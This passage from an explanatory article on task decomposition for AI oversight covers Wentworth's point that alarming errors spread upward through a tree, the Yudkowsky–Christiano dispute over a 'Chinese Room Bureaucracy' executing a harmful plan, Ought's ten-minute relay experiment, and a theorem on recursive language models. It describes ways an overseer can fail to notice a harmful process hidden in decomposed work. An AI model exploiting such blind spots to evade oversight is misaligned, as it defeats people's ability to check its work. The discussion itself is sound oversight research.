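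These errors start with a survival ratio *s* of about 5, because people are five times as likely to pass on an alarm as an ordinary finding. Voting would not help if the alarm persuades most readers, but checking it against something outside the tree might. Wentworth said he would be far more optimistic about a tree that could run experiments, and he thought people watching for this kind of selection might resist it. He gave no evidence of how often this selection happens. Its strength depends entirely on how much better false messages spread than true ones, and if true warnings are equally persuasive, the same selection helps them reach the top.

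### Good people who cannot see the whole

Four years earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had raised the more basic objection that even if a tree of good people solves a problem, their goodness may not influence the solution. MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018) gives his objections and Christiano's answers.

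Yudkowsky borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle, in which an English speaker produces Chinese replies by following rules for handling symbols. Searle used it to argue that a computer program does not understand anything. Yudkowsky thinks the system as a whole could understand Chinese, and he focuses on the person inside. If the system orders a meal in Chinese, that person's taste in food doesn't affect the order. Yudkowsky therefore called Christiano's tree a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". Its members each work for a day and pass on messages, and none knows the overall plan, so they could all be kind and honest and still carry out a harmful one.

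He asked Christiano how any number of workers who start the day knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by the evening, could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that takes advanced calculus to understand. He chose this example because no everyday comparison explains it, whereas acceleration gives people a feel for simpler ideas in calculus. Perhaps the workers could succeed by carrying out the steps of a program much cleverer than they are, but then they could not tell whether the program was using its invention for good or ill.

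Christiano replied that he does not assume good parts always make a good whole. In his view, a system becomes harmful when some process inside it optimizes for the wrong thing. He wants to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them without introducing one, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning people could end up running a harmful process, and that amplification would then achieve nothing.

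They also disagreed about whether the tree would keep improving. Yudkowsky compared amplification with AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. AlphaGo could learn from its own searches because the rules of the game decide who has won. A tree of people has no such outside standard, so it can get only as far as the people's own thinking takes it. Christiano accepted that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a short time.

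In the exchange MIRI published, Christiano described this as a disagreement about whether intellectual work can be decomposed. He proposed finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results, then testing them.

### Ten minutes for each programmer

Between September and November 2018, Ought tried a related experiment. Programmers worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing code. An easy one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each programmer had ten minutes to read the problem and earlier programmers' notes, make some progress, and leave notes and code for the next. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

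The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. On one problem, 41 players worked in turn and made good progress, but none noticed a mistake in a single line of code. On another, the final answer was wrong by 0.00000001. A player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and needing the whole ten minutes to read it. Progress was easiest when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug was harder, because it often required understanding both the problem and the code.

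Wentworth took the result as confirmation that people cannot divide such problems. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the whole problem alone. Ought concluded much less, because its organisers could not tell whether the cause was the choice of problems, the players, the software or the relay itself, and they did not carefully compare the relay with people working alone. Most players tried only a few problems, so they had little chance to learn how to divide the work.

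The published totals support this caution. The players worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. One person working without handovers would have needed about that long, so many of the relays may have stopped too early. The 41-player relay lasted almost seven hours, so it is stronger evidence of a real difficulty.

The relay was also a poor test of a task tree. Each player inherited everything earlier players had written and had to work out where to continue, much like a model that keeps revising one summary. In a tree, people would have received separate questions they could answer without knowing the original problem. Ought itself noted that the relay would be less relevant if tree-shaped splits turned out to be the important ones.

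The failure also gives little reason to prefer either side of the dispute, because both a critic and a supporter expected it. Shah, who was hopeful about task trees, had predicted that ten minutes would be almost hopeless for one of the harder problems, and that the relay would take over 50 times as long as he would alone. He thought that 30 minutes per person would have made a large difference.

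### Any computation can be divided

In one sense, any problem a computer can solve can be divided, because a computer works in tiny steps that people could carry out by hand. HCH could run any program if each person acted as one electronic switch. One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's argument called this trivial and useless for alignment, because all the reasoning would then be in the program.

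Yang and colleagues prove how far this kind of division can go for language models. In their system, a model can call itself on a subtask. The call opens a fresh context that contains only the subtask, and when the model has finished, it passes back the answer and discards the rest of its work. The contexts that are waiting for answers stay in storage, so the model only ever has to read the current one. Their main theorem says that if *n* is the length of the input and *S*(*n*) is at least *n*, then

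TIME(2^O(*S*(*n*))) ⊆ RM(O(*S*(*n*)), ∞, ∞)

The left side is the set of problems a computer can solve in time exponential in *S*(*n*). The right side is the set a recursive model can solve with a context proportional to *S*(*n*), if there is no limit on how deeply its calls are nested or how much text it writes in total. The next table compares ways of working when the context may grow only polynomially with the length of the input, for example as its square or cube.

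| How the model works | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|
| One continuous text | Those that take polynomial time |
| Summarising its work as it goes, or nesting calls to a fixed depth | Those that take polynomial memory |
| Nesting calls to any depth | Those that take exponential time |

They also prove that no more elaborate way of organising the calls can do fundamentally better within the same limits.

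The proof depends on dividing a computation into small questions. A simple computer can work by reading and changing symbols on a long tape, one square at a time. The contents of a given square after step 1,000 depend only on the contents of that square and its two neighbours after step 999. A model can therefore work out what is in the square by asking three questions about the previous step, each of which leads to three more, until it reaches the original tape. Each question is short, because even in a computation of a trillion steps, 40 binary digits are enough to specify the step and another 40 the square.

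Going back just 20 steps in this way leads to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, questions about the original tape, although they concern only 41 squares. Storing answers for reuse avoids most of the repetition, but the basic system in the theorem does not do this. The theorem covers what is possible with a small context, but not how many questions it takes.

The theorem also does little to help an overseer who cannot read the material. Because *S*(*n*) must be at least *n*, the context must hold the entire input. Yang and colleagues point out that recursion does not shorten the text a call has to read. The theorem covers long reasoning about an input that fits in the context, such as a difficult position in a board game, but it does not show that someone who can read only three pages at a time can judge a book.

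Their experiments test whether models can learn a way of splitting a task that people already know. They trained a model with three billion parameters on logic puzzles, using examples from a standard search method that tries a value for one variable, calls itself on the remaining puzzle and goes back if that fails. The model answered 95% of medium puzzles correctly, compared with 55% for GPT-4o without such training. On hard puzzles, which were not in its training data, it scored 64%, where guessing would have scored 50%. Every call also included the original puzzle, so the model had the whole problem available while working on each part.

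Another experiment used Go on a four-by-four board. When a small model worked in one continuous text, it correctly said who would win in 96.9% of positions, but only 81.6% of its answers came with a valid search that proved them. With recursive calls, the figures were 99.2% and 96.9%. Someone checking only the final answers would have seen almost no difference between the two methods. The researchers could detect the invalid searches because they used a program that had the correct result for every position and the rules for combining results.

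### Checking steps and understanding the plan

Most tasks that need a human overseer have no such program. Suppose a developer splits a simulation of a town's water supply into ten million sums and gives each one to a different clerk. The combined result indicates that the town needs a new well. Other clerks can check every sum to confirm that the simulation was followed correctly, but they can't tell whether a company that sells wells designed it to give that answer, because no individual sum contains any sign of this.

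Yudkowsky's objection applies fully to work divided in this way, but people can trust a result even when no one has seen all of its details. When thousands of officials count the votes in a national election, no one person looks at every ballot. People can still trust the total because any one person can understand why adding up the local counts gives the right answer, however many ballots there are, and observers can check any local count they like.

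The theorem guarantees that any computation can be split, but supervision also requires the overseer to understand why correct answers to the parts would settle the question. Counting votes meets this condition, and so does finding the highest age in a medical trial. To judge whether a research plan is safe, however, the overseer would need to know which questions about it matter and why the answers together are enough. Working that out may take most of the understanding that the split was meant to make unnecessary.
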